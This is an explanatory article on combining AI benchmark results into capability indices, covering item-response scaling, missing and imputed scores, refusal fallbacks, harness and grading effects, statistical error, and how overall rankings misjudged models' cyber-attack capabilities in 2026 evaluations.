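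One remedy is to estimate several abilities at once. The research institute Ai2 does this with BenchMIRT, which analyses results on individual questions to separate the capabilities behind them. In many such models, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person, which can be done by face or by voice. The designer still has to decide how to combine the several scores for each AI model.

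### CAISI's version

CAISI runs its own tests, so it has results for individual tasks and can keep the harness and budget the same for every model. It uses the version of the item-response model with one common slope because it is simple and predicts well. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI (2026) chose to give equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

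If OTIS-AIME, a mathematics test with 30 problems, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 489 software repairs, have the same weight, one mathematics problem counts as much as about 16 repairs.

CAISI reports abilities on an Elo-like scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). One unit of *θ* is therefore about 174 points. In the May table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. The 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

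The gaps on single benchmarks look much smaller. The last column divides GPT-5.5's odds of success by DeepSeek V4 Pro's, using odds calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
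| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% | Infinite |

None of the finite ratios in the table comes near 14, partly because CAISI's figure applies to each task, while the table compares whole benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the weaker model succeeds 99% of the time on 40 easy ones, 50% of the time on 20 medium ones, and 0.1% of the time on 40 very hard ones, or about 50% overall. A stronger model with 14 times the odds on every task gains almost nothing on the easy and very hard tasks, so it succeeds about 59% of the time overall. The odds ratio for the whole benchmark is then only about 1.5.

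The more the tasks vary in difficulty, the more a benchmark's total score understates the difference in odds per task. Moderate variation could explain why the estimate is 14 when the ratios on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are 4 or 5. The range of difficulty would have to be implausibly wide to explain the results on FrontierScience, or on PUMaC, where the two models tied. A few faulty or exceptionally hard questions may be limiting both models' scores there, or GPT-5.5 may have a smaller lead in those subjects. The single ability estimate is a compromise between domains where the gap is large and domains where it is small.

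The fit also used seven benchmarks that are missing from the table. GPT-5.5's perfect score on OTIS-AIME can only raise its estimated ability. CAISI's margins of error are 28 points for each model, which would put the ratio between about 11 and 18 if the two errors are independent. These margins assume that a single ability can describe each model, which may be wrong.

The order of the models depends much less on these details. With each domain weighted equally, the scores in CAISI's table average 83% for GPT-5.5, 71% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's estimates of 1260, 999 and 800 give the same order. Unlike an average, the fit can also place models with missing results. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used the item-response model to estimate the 32% in the table.

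The choice of benchmarks can affect ability estimates more than the choice of statistical model. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models, based on a set of benchmarks that included non-public tests and that CAISI had committed to before seeing the results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked comparable to models released only two months earlier.

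CAISI has since fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks. In its July report, the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability but Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capability. Even within one domain, a single ability score can hide opposite results. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive-Diamond (70.5% against 65.6%) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7% against 57.2%). A single scale can't reproduce this reversal because it predicts that the model with the higher ability will score higher on both benchmarks.

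### How well these models predict new scores

A single ability value per model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues cross-validated an earlier version of the Epoch index, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They divided the scores into ten parts and predicted each part from a fit to the other nine. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

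Some of that success comes from estimating which benchmarks are easy, and would remain even if every model had the same ability. A harder test is whether the index explains the differences between models on a single benchmark. In the fitted data, it explained an average of 71% of those differences on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

An error of 10 points is small compared with the range of models since 2023 but larger than many gaps between current leaders. In data that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with extended reasoning) and GPT-5 mini (at medium effort) both had a capability of about 142 and scored 78% on OTIS-AIME. But on FrontierMath, GPT-5 mini scored 19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10%.

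The errors also have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified than its estimated capability predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch's four-axis version can allow for such differences.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The objection is that the size of these steps comes from the S-shaped curve Epoch assumed, and other curves fit the data equally well.

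Ho and colleagues tried one such alternative, replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It predicted held-out scores just as well, accounting for 87% of the variation. But the two curves can give different values to the same improvement on a benchmark, although in the table a rise from 50% to 70% counts as one step on either scale.

| Improvement | Steps with a straight line | Steps with an S-shaped curve |
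|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70% to 90% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% to 98% | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The curves differ mostly near the ends, so the assumption matters less for models with many scores in the middle range. Even there, the data can determine the size of steps on the capability scale only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. If each benchmark could have any rising curve, a designer could stretch one part of the scale and compress another without changing any prediction.

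This affects claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses the index as one of four measures and concludes that progress sped up around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' capability began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. However, their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

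The benchmarks also changed in the same period. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models improved most. An index built from them could therefore show faster progress than one built from a wider range of work. Epoch AI also says that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Progress that is steady on one scale may not be steady on another. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a gain of five points every few months is linear growth on the index but exponential growth in task length. Benchmark results cannot establish which scale better represents "capability".

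CAISI's units have a more definite meaning. If one slope fits every task, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten at any level. But these are the odds of success on CAISI's tasks, and how much a tenfold increase matters could range from a great deal to almost nothing, depending on the kind of work.

A reader can avoid most of the problem by converting index values back into expected scores on familiar tests, as Epoch does in one of its charts. In the earlier data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an index value of 130, scored 7% on OTIS-AIME and 1% on FrontierMath. GPT-5, at 150, scored 87% and 25%. Stretching the scale between 130 and 150 would not change those percentages.

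## Handling missing results, refusals, harness effects and uncertainty

Every method of combining scores starts from a table of results. Gaps and inconsistencies in that table can change a ranking more than the choice of formula does.

### Missing results

The simplest way to handle missing scores is to keep only the models that have a score in every environment. In OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, that would leave only the two OpenAI models. Keeping only the environments where every model has a score would leave just the shell test.

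Averaging whatever scores a model has keeps every model in the ranking, but the ranking can be misleading. Claude Fable 5 averages 60.7 over its three scores and Claude Fable 5.1 averages 56.8 over its two, although Fable 5.1 did better on both tests they share. Fable 5 ranks higher only because it also has a score on BrowseComp, where scores are all around 90.

Imputation fills a gap with an estimate. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 the average of the four known BrowseComp scores, 90.0, would raise its own average over the same three tests to 67.9. The estimate can be rough, because Fable 5.1 would stay ahead with any BrowseComp score above 68.6. The same approach fails for games, where the three known scores range from 7.8 to 99.9. Filling a gap with the highest of these instead of the lowest would raise a model's four-test average by 23 points.

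The right treatment also depends on why a result is missing. CAISI had technical problems running GPT-5.4 mini on ARC-AGI-2, which is little evidence of the model's ability, so an estimate is reasonable. The same applies when the reason is cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks but left out Claude Opus 4.1 on one because the runs were expected to cost about $20,000. But Zhang and colleagues left DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview out of two benchmarks because it can't process images. For a buyer whose work involves images, the right score on those benchmarks is zero. If a developer hasn't published a result, it may well be poor, and imputing the average would reward the developer for withholding it.

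An item-response model can use more of the available information to predict an agent's result on each task it did not try. This corrects for the attempted tasks being easier or harder than the rest. In its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used this method to impute a score of 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, because DeepSeek had tried only some of them. However, if the ability estimate also draws on mathematics and science, the imputed cyber score partly reflects those subjects. This matters little in an overall ranking, but it makes the score a weak basis for judging cyber risk.

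Imputed scores also tend to look more certain than they are. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI still listed 32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a footnote but no margin of error. The other models' scores on the test had standard errors of about 3 points. If the subset was a quarter of the tasks, chance would give a standard error of about 5.5 points, before any error in the item-response model. One remedy is to fill in the missing score many times with random draws from the range of plausible values and recalculate the composite each time. The spread of the results shows how much the missing score could affect the composite.

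Imputing missing results can affect a ranking. *TabArena* (2025), which compares machine-learning methods on tables of data, reports that imputed results produce some very bad scores and that the ranking changes under measures less sensitive to them. Unequal coverage can be fairly harmless, though. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examined 1,302 attempts by four agents that had run on different mixes of web benchmarks. Adjusting for the mix moved scores by up to 5.1 points but didn't reverse the order.

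### Who chooses the tests

A developer that publishes only some results also chooses which results are missing. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, about two months behind the leading US models. On the suite that CAISI had fixed in advance, it performed like GPT-5, about eight months behind. Two of the nine tests CAISI listed, ARC-AGI-2 and the software test PortBench, used tasks that weren't public.

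PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond account for the difference. On these three tests, V4 Pro averaged 41% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 56%. On the other six, which cover science, mathematics and software repair, V4 Pro averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known public tests, which private tests would expose. But CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so V4 Pro may simply be weaker at the skills these three tests measure.

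CAISI's choice is open to criticism too. It built two of the three decisive tests itself, and outsiders can't check PortBench because it is private. Cyber and abstract reasoning each get a fifth of the weight but have only one test in the published table, and the cyber score is the imputed one. Committing to a suite in advance stops an evaluator from picking tests to suit the results, but it doesn't make the suite neutral. CAISI is also a US government body comparing a Chinese model with American ones. Its chart contrasting the two suites shows only the CAISI tests on which V4 Pro lagged, although the eight-month estimate uses the whole suite.

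The two-month estimate applies to work like the tests DeepSeek chose, and the eight-month estimate applies to an equal mix of CAISI's five domains, so neither is the single correct figure for the gap. CAISI's estimate is better supported as a general claim because DeepSeek could choose its tests after seeing the scores.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Two-thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or agents, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Kimi K3's estimated lag behind US models was about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis index and about 5 months on a preliminary version of the Epoch index. An evaluator can limit the effect of test selection by fixing the list of tests in advance, publishing every result, and recalculating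 the score with each test left out in turn.

### Refusals and substitute models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate programs that block requests in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered blocked requests. Most testers used the API, where they got no answer to a blocked request unless they had turned on the same fallback.

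A tester could therefore count the substitute's answers, count every blocked task as a failure, or score only the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, published the first two scores for Fable 5, and again for Fable 5.1 in September. The two models' overall scores, called the Vals Index, come from different dates, so the useful comparison is across each row.

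| Model | Test | Substitute's answers counted | Blocked tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Vals Index | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Vals Index | 67.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 22.9% | 10.7% |

Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, while its overall score barely changed. Someone who saw only the Vals Index would not know that the model was nearly unusable for some kinds of science questions. *Claude Fable 5* (2026) says that Vals AI used the fallback because of the high refusal rate.

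Fable 5 fell back to a substitute model, Opus 4.8, on about 8% of tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted the substitute's answers and ranked Fable 5 first with 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. If Opus 4.8 answered about 65% of those tasks correctly, and the tasks had typical weight in the score, counting them as failures would lower Fable 5's score by about 5 points, which is its whole lead.

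On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled without help, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. When the tasks diverted from Fable 5 are included, it passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed private questions.

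The three methods can give very different results on SRE Bench, which is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a substitute helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The published percentages imply that 60 tasks succeeded (22.9%), 28 of them without a substitute (10.7% of all tasks). Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. That isn't a fair estimate for the whole test either, because the blocked tasks may have been harder.

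For a buyer whose own system will use the fallback, the score with fallback is the right one. Otherwise, it is the score that counts refusals as failures. Neither score measures what the underlying model can do. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should treat a refusal as a missing result, because scoring it as zero would make a well-guarded model look harmless. The best remedy is to test without the safeguards. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer safeguards switched off. It left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so these scores could still be too low.

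The date and settings also belong with the score, because developers adjust safeguards after release. In a revised system card, for example, Anthropic reports that its safeguard for work on developing frontier language models now triggers fallback to an Opus model.

### Harnesses, budgets and grading

Zhang and colleagues provide some of the clearest data on how much of a score is due to the harness. They ran four models in four general-purpose harnesses, with matched tools and budgets and four attempts at every task. The next table gives each combination's plain average over four benchmarks, which cover software repair, command-line work, customer service and planning with long documents.

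| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K2.7 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | **33.9** | 31.9 | 24.4 | 19.4 |
| OpenCode | 37.3 | **43.2** | 40.0 | 25.1 |
| Pi CLI | 39.5 | 36.8 | **40.2** | 25.0 |
| Codex CLI | 43.4 | **49.3** | 34.4 | 28.6 |

Three different models come first, depending on the harness. Only Qwen ranks the same in every harness, in last place. A leaderboard that tested every model in one harness would look fair, but its choice of harness would determine which of the three came first.

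The harness affects scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. For each benchmark, the variation in scores among the 16 combinations of model and harness can be split into differences between the models' averages, differences between the harnesses' averages, and a remainder that reflects both chance and how well particular models and harnesses work together.

| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Pairing and chance |
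|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (services) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45 (software repair) | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench (long documents) | 9% | 67% | 23% |

On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax M3 scored 87.0 with Codex CLI and 12.7 with Pi CLI. Such a benchmark measures how well the software manages a model's context more than it measures the model's own capability, so including it in a composite score for "model capability" mostly adds information about the software.

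Some low scores come from runs that never finished properly. On AgentSkillOS, a test of choosing skills and producing files, MiniMax M3 scored 36.4 with Codex CLI. Only a little over a third of the runs ended normally with a result the grader could use, but those runs averaged about 95. Reporting the share of valid runs beside the score helps readers distinguish a model that can't do the work from one whose harness keeps failing.

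The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 21,730 runs, supports the same conclusion with other models. Kapoor and colleagues compared harnesses built for specific benchmarks with a general-purpose harness. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on software repair. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with one harness and OpenAI models with another, so using either harness for all models would have favoured one company's models.

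Kapoor and colleagues also found faults in the environments. On three benchmarks, agents met obstacles such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though these didn't necessarily cause the failures. One harness for an airline customer-service test contained examples from the test itself, so they dropped its results.

Budgets are also part of the setup. On the web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and harness cost $171 to run and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two points. Higher reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The prompt can also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

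The number of attempts is easy to overlook. MiniMax M3 with OpenCode solved 62.8% of SWE-bench-45 tasks on an average attempt, but solved 82.2% at least once in four attempts. A composite score that mixes these two measures favours agents whose results use the second.

An evaluator who wants to compare models should run each one in several harnesses with the same budget and average the results. If the goal is to choose a product, it makes more sense to test each model in the harness the buyer will use. If the evaluator can use only one harness, the ranking should list model-harness pairs rather than models alone.

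Grading code needs the same care, because correcting it can change rankings. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) identified three errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the leaderboard's maintainers reproduced and disclosed them within five weeks. The paper also describes a legitimate correction to the grading of another customer-service test that moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. If maintainers correct a grader in June but don't rescore the runs from February, the leaderboard compares models graded by different rules. Keeping the full record of every run makes rescoring possible.

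### Error from tasks and error from environments

Even with a complete table and identical harnesses, the scores contain chance error. If an agent attempts *n* independent tasks and has a success rate of *p*, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

An agent that wins half of 20 card games has a standard error of 11.2 points. For 144 shell tasks at the same success rate, it is 4.2 points. The standard error of a plain average of the two scores is

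√(11.2² + 4.2²) / 2 ≈ 6.0 points

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error of 6.0, or 12 points. The card game accounts for 88% of the error variance, so doubling the number of card games to 40 would reduce the standard error to 4.5, while doubling the number of shell tasks would only reduce it to 5.8.

The same error could affect AgentBench's published ranking. If its card game were scored simply as a win or loss, an error of 11.2 points would move the overall score by 0.12, more than twice the 0.05 gap between claude-2 and claude v1.3.

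For a more complicated composite, an evaluator can estimate the error by resampling, also called bootstrapping. A computer randomly draws as many tasks from each environment as the original test had, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the composite from this sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The range covering the middle 95% of the results gives a margin of error.

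All attempts at a task have to stay together in these samples. Four attempts at each of 45 tasks make 180 results, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of 3.7 points at a 50% success rate. If an agent always repeats its first result, there are only 45 independent results and the standard error is 7.5 points. All agents' results on a task should stay together as well, because a hard task lowers every agent's score and this shared effect cancels out when the agents are compared.

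Zhang and colleagues followed this procedure with 2,000 samples. Pi CLI scored 3.5 points higher than Codex CLI on their overall measure of harnesses, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.3 to 7.1, so the order of the two is uncertain.

Resampling tasks shows how much the score might change with other tasks from the same environments. Estimating how well the score applies to other environments requires resampling whole environments. With only four environments, nearly a third of the resamples would contain no shell tasks, and the scores would vary wildly. This variation reflects real uncertainty, because four environments are a very small sample of everything an agent might do.

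The error has two parts. If *s* is the standard deviation of skills specific to one environment, *e* is the standard deviation of results on single tasks, and there are *k* environments with *n* tasks each, then

standard error = √(*s*² / *k* + *e*² / (*kn*))

Adding tasks shrinks only the second part. In the earlier example of two environments, *s* was 8 points. With the same *s* and four environments, the first part alone leaves an error of 4 points, however many tasks each environment has. The error in predicting the score in a fifth environment is larger, √(4² + 8²) or about 9 points, because the agent's specific skill there is unknown. By comparison, the general abilities of the leading models in that example had a standard deviation of only 4 points.

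GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 1 point on the web to 92 in games, so it is hard to predict how large the lead would be in a fifth environment. Leading in all four is some evidence of a general advantage, but a model with even odds of leading in each environment would also lead in all four one time in 16.

Hardy and colleagues estimated how much adding tasks or benchmarks would improve reliability, using nine agent benchmarks. For ranking models regardless of harness, even infinitely many extra tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most about 0.10. On the web benchmark Online-Mind2Web, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost roughly $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for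 the full set. These projections assume that new environments resemble the nine in the study, and a hospital database or a power grid might not.

In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models for this kind of analysis, because these models can estimate each item's difficulty and the sources of variation together. Some leaderboards show uncertainty in the ranking. *CoArena* (2026), which compares agents that operate computers, gives a range such as "1 to 3" when an agent's exact rank can't be determined from the data, and withholds the rating of any agent with fewer than 30 comparisons.

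### Varying the design

Error bars don't cover the designer's choices, such as the weights and the normalisation. The handbook on composite indicators published by the OECD and the European Commission advises designers to vary those choices and report how the ranking changes.

As a small example, this check ranks the six AgentBench models on two scales, raw percentages and scores divided by the original 27-model averages. On each scale, it ranks the models once with all eight environments weighted equally and then again with each environment left out in turn, which gives 18 rankings in total.

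| Model | Published order | Range of ranks | Most common rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 1 | 1 | 1 (18 of 18) |
| claude-3 opus | 2 | 2–3 | 2 (17 of 18) |
| claude-2 | 3 | 2–3 | 3 (17 of 18) |
| claude-instant | 4 | 4–6 | 4 (11 of 18) |
| chat-bison-001 | 5 | 4–6 | 5 (11 of 18) |
| text-davinci-002 | 6 | 4–6 | 6 (10 of 18) |

The top three places hardly depend on the design, but each of the other three models can finish anywhere from fourth to sixth. The published scores of 1.60, 1.39 and 1.25 do not show this. Claude-2 passes claude-3 opus only on raw percentages that exclude web browsing, where Claude-2 scored zero, and its lead is a hundredth of a point.

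A fuller check would draw thousands of sets of weights from a range that the designer can defend, pick a normalisation method at random each time, and resample the tasks. The resulting range of ranks for each model would reflect both chance in the sampling of tasks and the designer's choices. The weights need limits because, if any one environment could have all the weight, almost any model that leads in at least one environment could come first.

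Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler check on their ranking of harnesses by leaving out each of the six benchmarks and three models in turn. OpenCode stayed first every time. Pi CLI was second or third, and DeepAgents was third or fourth. Codex CLI ranged from second to fourth, falling to last place only when they left out LOCA-Bench, the benchmark on which it had beaten the other harnesses by a wide margin.

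## Cases where overall standing misjudged a dangerous capability

A model's overall score can make a dangerous capability seem greater or smaller than it is. In the case of cyber-attacks, this may lead people to overestimate the threat or prepare for it too late. During 2026, government institutes and private companies published cyber results for several models that already had well-known overall scores. There are real differences between the models' cyber results and their overall standing, but some are much smaller than they first appear.

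### What the cyber tests measure

An attacker has to find a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and then develop an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Attacking a whole organisation also requires sustaining a plan over many steps and many machines. Each of the main tests covers only part of this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) designed the narrow tasks and The Last Ones, and the security company Irregular designed CyScenarioBench.

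| Test | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning a known flaw into a working exploit | Share of 16 milestones reached, averaged over 41 flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solving hard hacking puzzles | Share of 285 puzzles solved |
| AISI's narrow tasks | Separate cyber skills at four levels of difficulty | Share of 70 tasks solved |
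| The Last Ones | Sustaining an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines | Steps completed, out of 32 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carrying out attacks that have several stages | Share of runs completed |

The highest ExploitBench milestone is arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program on the target. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish The Last Ones. Its simulated network has no active defenders and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could attack a well-defended company.

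### Kimi K3: third overall, far behind the leaders in cyber

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Artificial Analysis placed it third on the Intelligence Index with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and called it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Other organisations drew broader conclusions. The risk-analysis company RANE cited the index when it wrote that Kimi K3 "exceeds or nearly matches" the capabilities of the most advanced publicly released US models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model might rival the best American systems, but cautioned that early benchmarks could overstate its reliability. Neither made a claim about cyber-attacks, but a reader who took "capabilities" to include cyber would have expected Kimi K3 to be close to the leaders there too.

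A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment that found Kimi K3 well below the leading US models. The table combines their results with two figures from press coverage: the leaders' average score (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*) and GLM-5.2's count of full exploits (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

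| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's 32% on ExploitBench means it reached about 5 of the 16 milestones on an average task. A model that fully exploited 13 of the 41 flaws and reached no milestones on the others would have the same score, but would be far more dangerous. Kimi K3 did not reach the last milestone on any task. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because a model with a success rate of 7% would succeed at least once in 41 independent tasks about 95% of the time.

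In the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps over ten attempts. It completed all 32 in one attempt, so the other nine must have averaged only about 15. Someone who saw only the overall average might have concluded that the model always stopped about halfway. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

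Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. The most capable models in earlier tests completed the network in six and seven of their ten attempts, so Kimi K3 was clearly less reliable, but it could now do the task.

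The size of the index's error also depends on which models Kimi K3 is compared with. Artificial Analysis had called it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which scored 38.1% and 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was therefore 6 to 9 points behind those two models, compared with 44 points behind the leaders. The smaller gap is approximate because CAISI reported slightly different scores for GLM-5.2 in its two publications, 21.4% in one and 24% in the other.

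The institutes don't name the leading models. They may include Anthropic's Mythos models, which RANE notes were missing from the public rankings because Anthropic had not released them to the public. The group's 76% average is well above the 57.2% that CAISI reported for Claude Mythos Preview earlier that month, so the group must include a stronger model. The contrast between Kimi K3's third place in the index and its cyber results may come partly from comparing it with models that the index didn't rank.

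The evidence is strongest for exploit development. UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, where all the vulnerabilities come from one piece of software.

Tests by a second evaluator support a milder version of the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks. Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen complete a CyScenarioBench scenario. But it solved nothing on the company's hardest suite, which involves open-ended research on real targets. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to poor reliability over long operations than to a lack of basic cybersecurity knowledge.

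Nobody has established why Kimi K3 did worse in exploit development than its overall rank suggested. The Decoder suggests distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to familiar benchmarks in a way that weakened its other abilities. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot, and offered this as an impression rather than a measured result. Moonshot may also have put less effort into exploit development than US companies did.

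### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro: how many months behind?

Evaluators often express a model's standing as a lag. They find the leading model that performed about as well and count the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for two Chinese models that CAISI had also assessed.

| Model | Overall (CAISI) | Cyber (CAISI) | Narrow tasks (AISI) | The Last Ones (AISI) |
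|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months | 4 months | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | – | 5 months | More than 7 months |

The overall estimate slightly understated GLM-5.2's cyber capability, whereas it had overstated Kimi K3's. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 overall but with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber. Anyone using the overall lag to predict when an open-weight model would reach a given level of cyber ability would have picked a date about two months too late.

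No prominent source seems to have made that mistake, since CAISI published both estimates together. The developer, Z.ai, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on coding but reported no cyber results. CAISI disagreed about the coding. On PortBench, its private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 in CAISI's May report. The gap was smaller on the cyber test CTF-Archive-Diamond, at 39% against 46%, which fits the difference between the two lags.

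GLM-5.2 also matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically skilled novices to those for experts with at least ten years' experience. In the simulated network, however, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.2's overall lag of six months lies between its lags on the two cyber tests, so it was ahead of its general standing on the narrow tasks and behind it in the simulated network.

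AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had many more narrow tasks than networks. It also points out that an attack may stall because the model plans poorly over long tasks, not because it lacks cyber skill. Knowing the cause helps in understanding the model, but the attack has failed in either case.

Lags are a coarse measure. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two months apart, so a small error in the ability estimate for GLM-5.2 could change which of them GLM-5.2 matches and remove the difference between the two lags.

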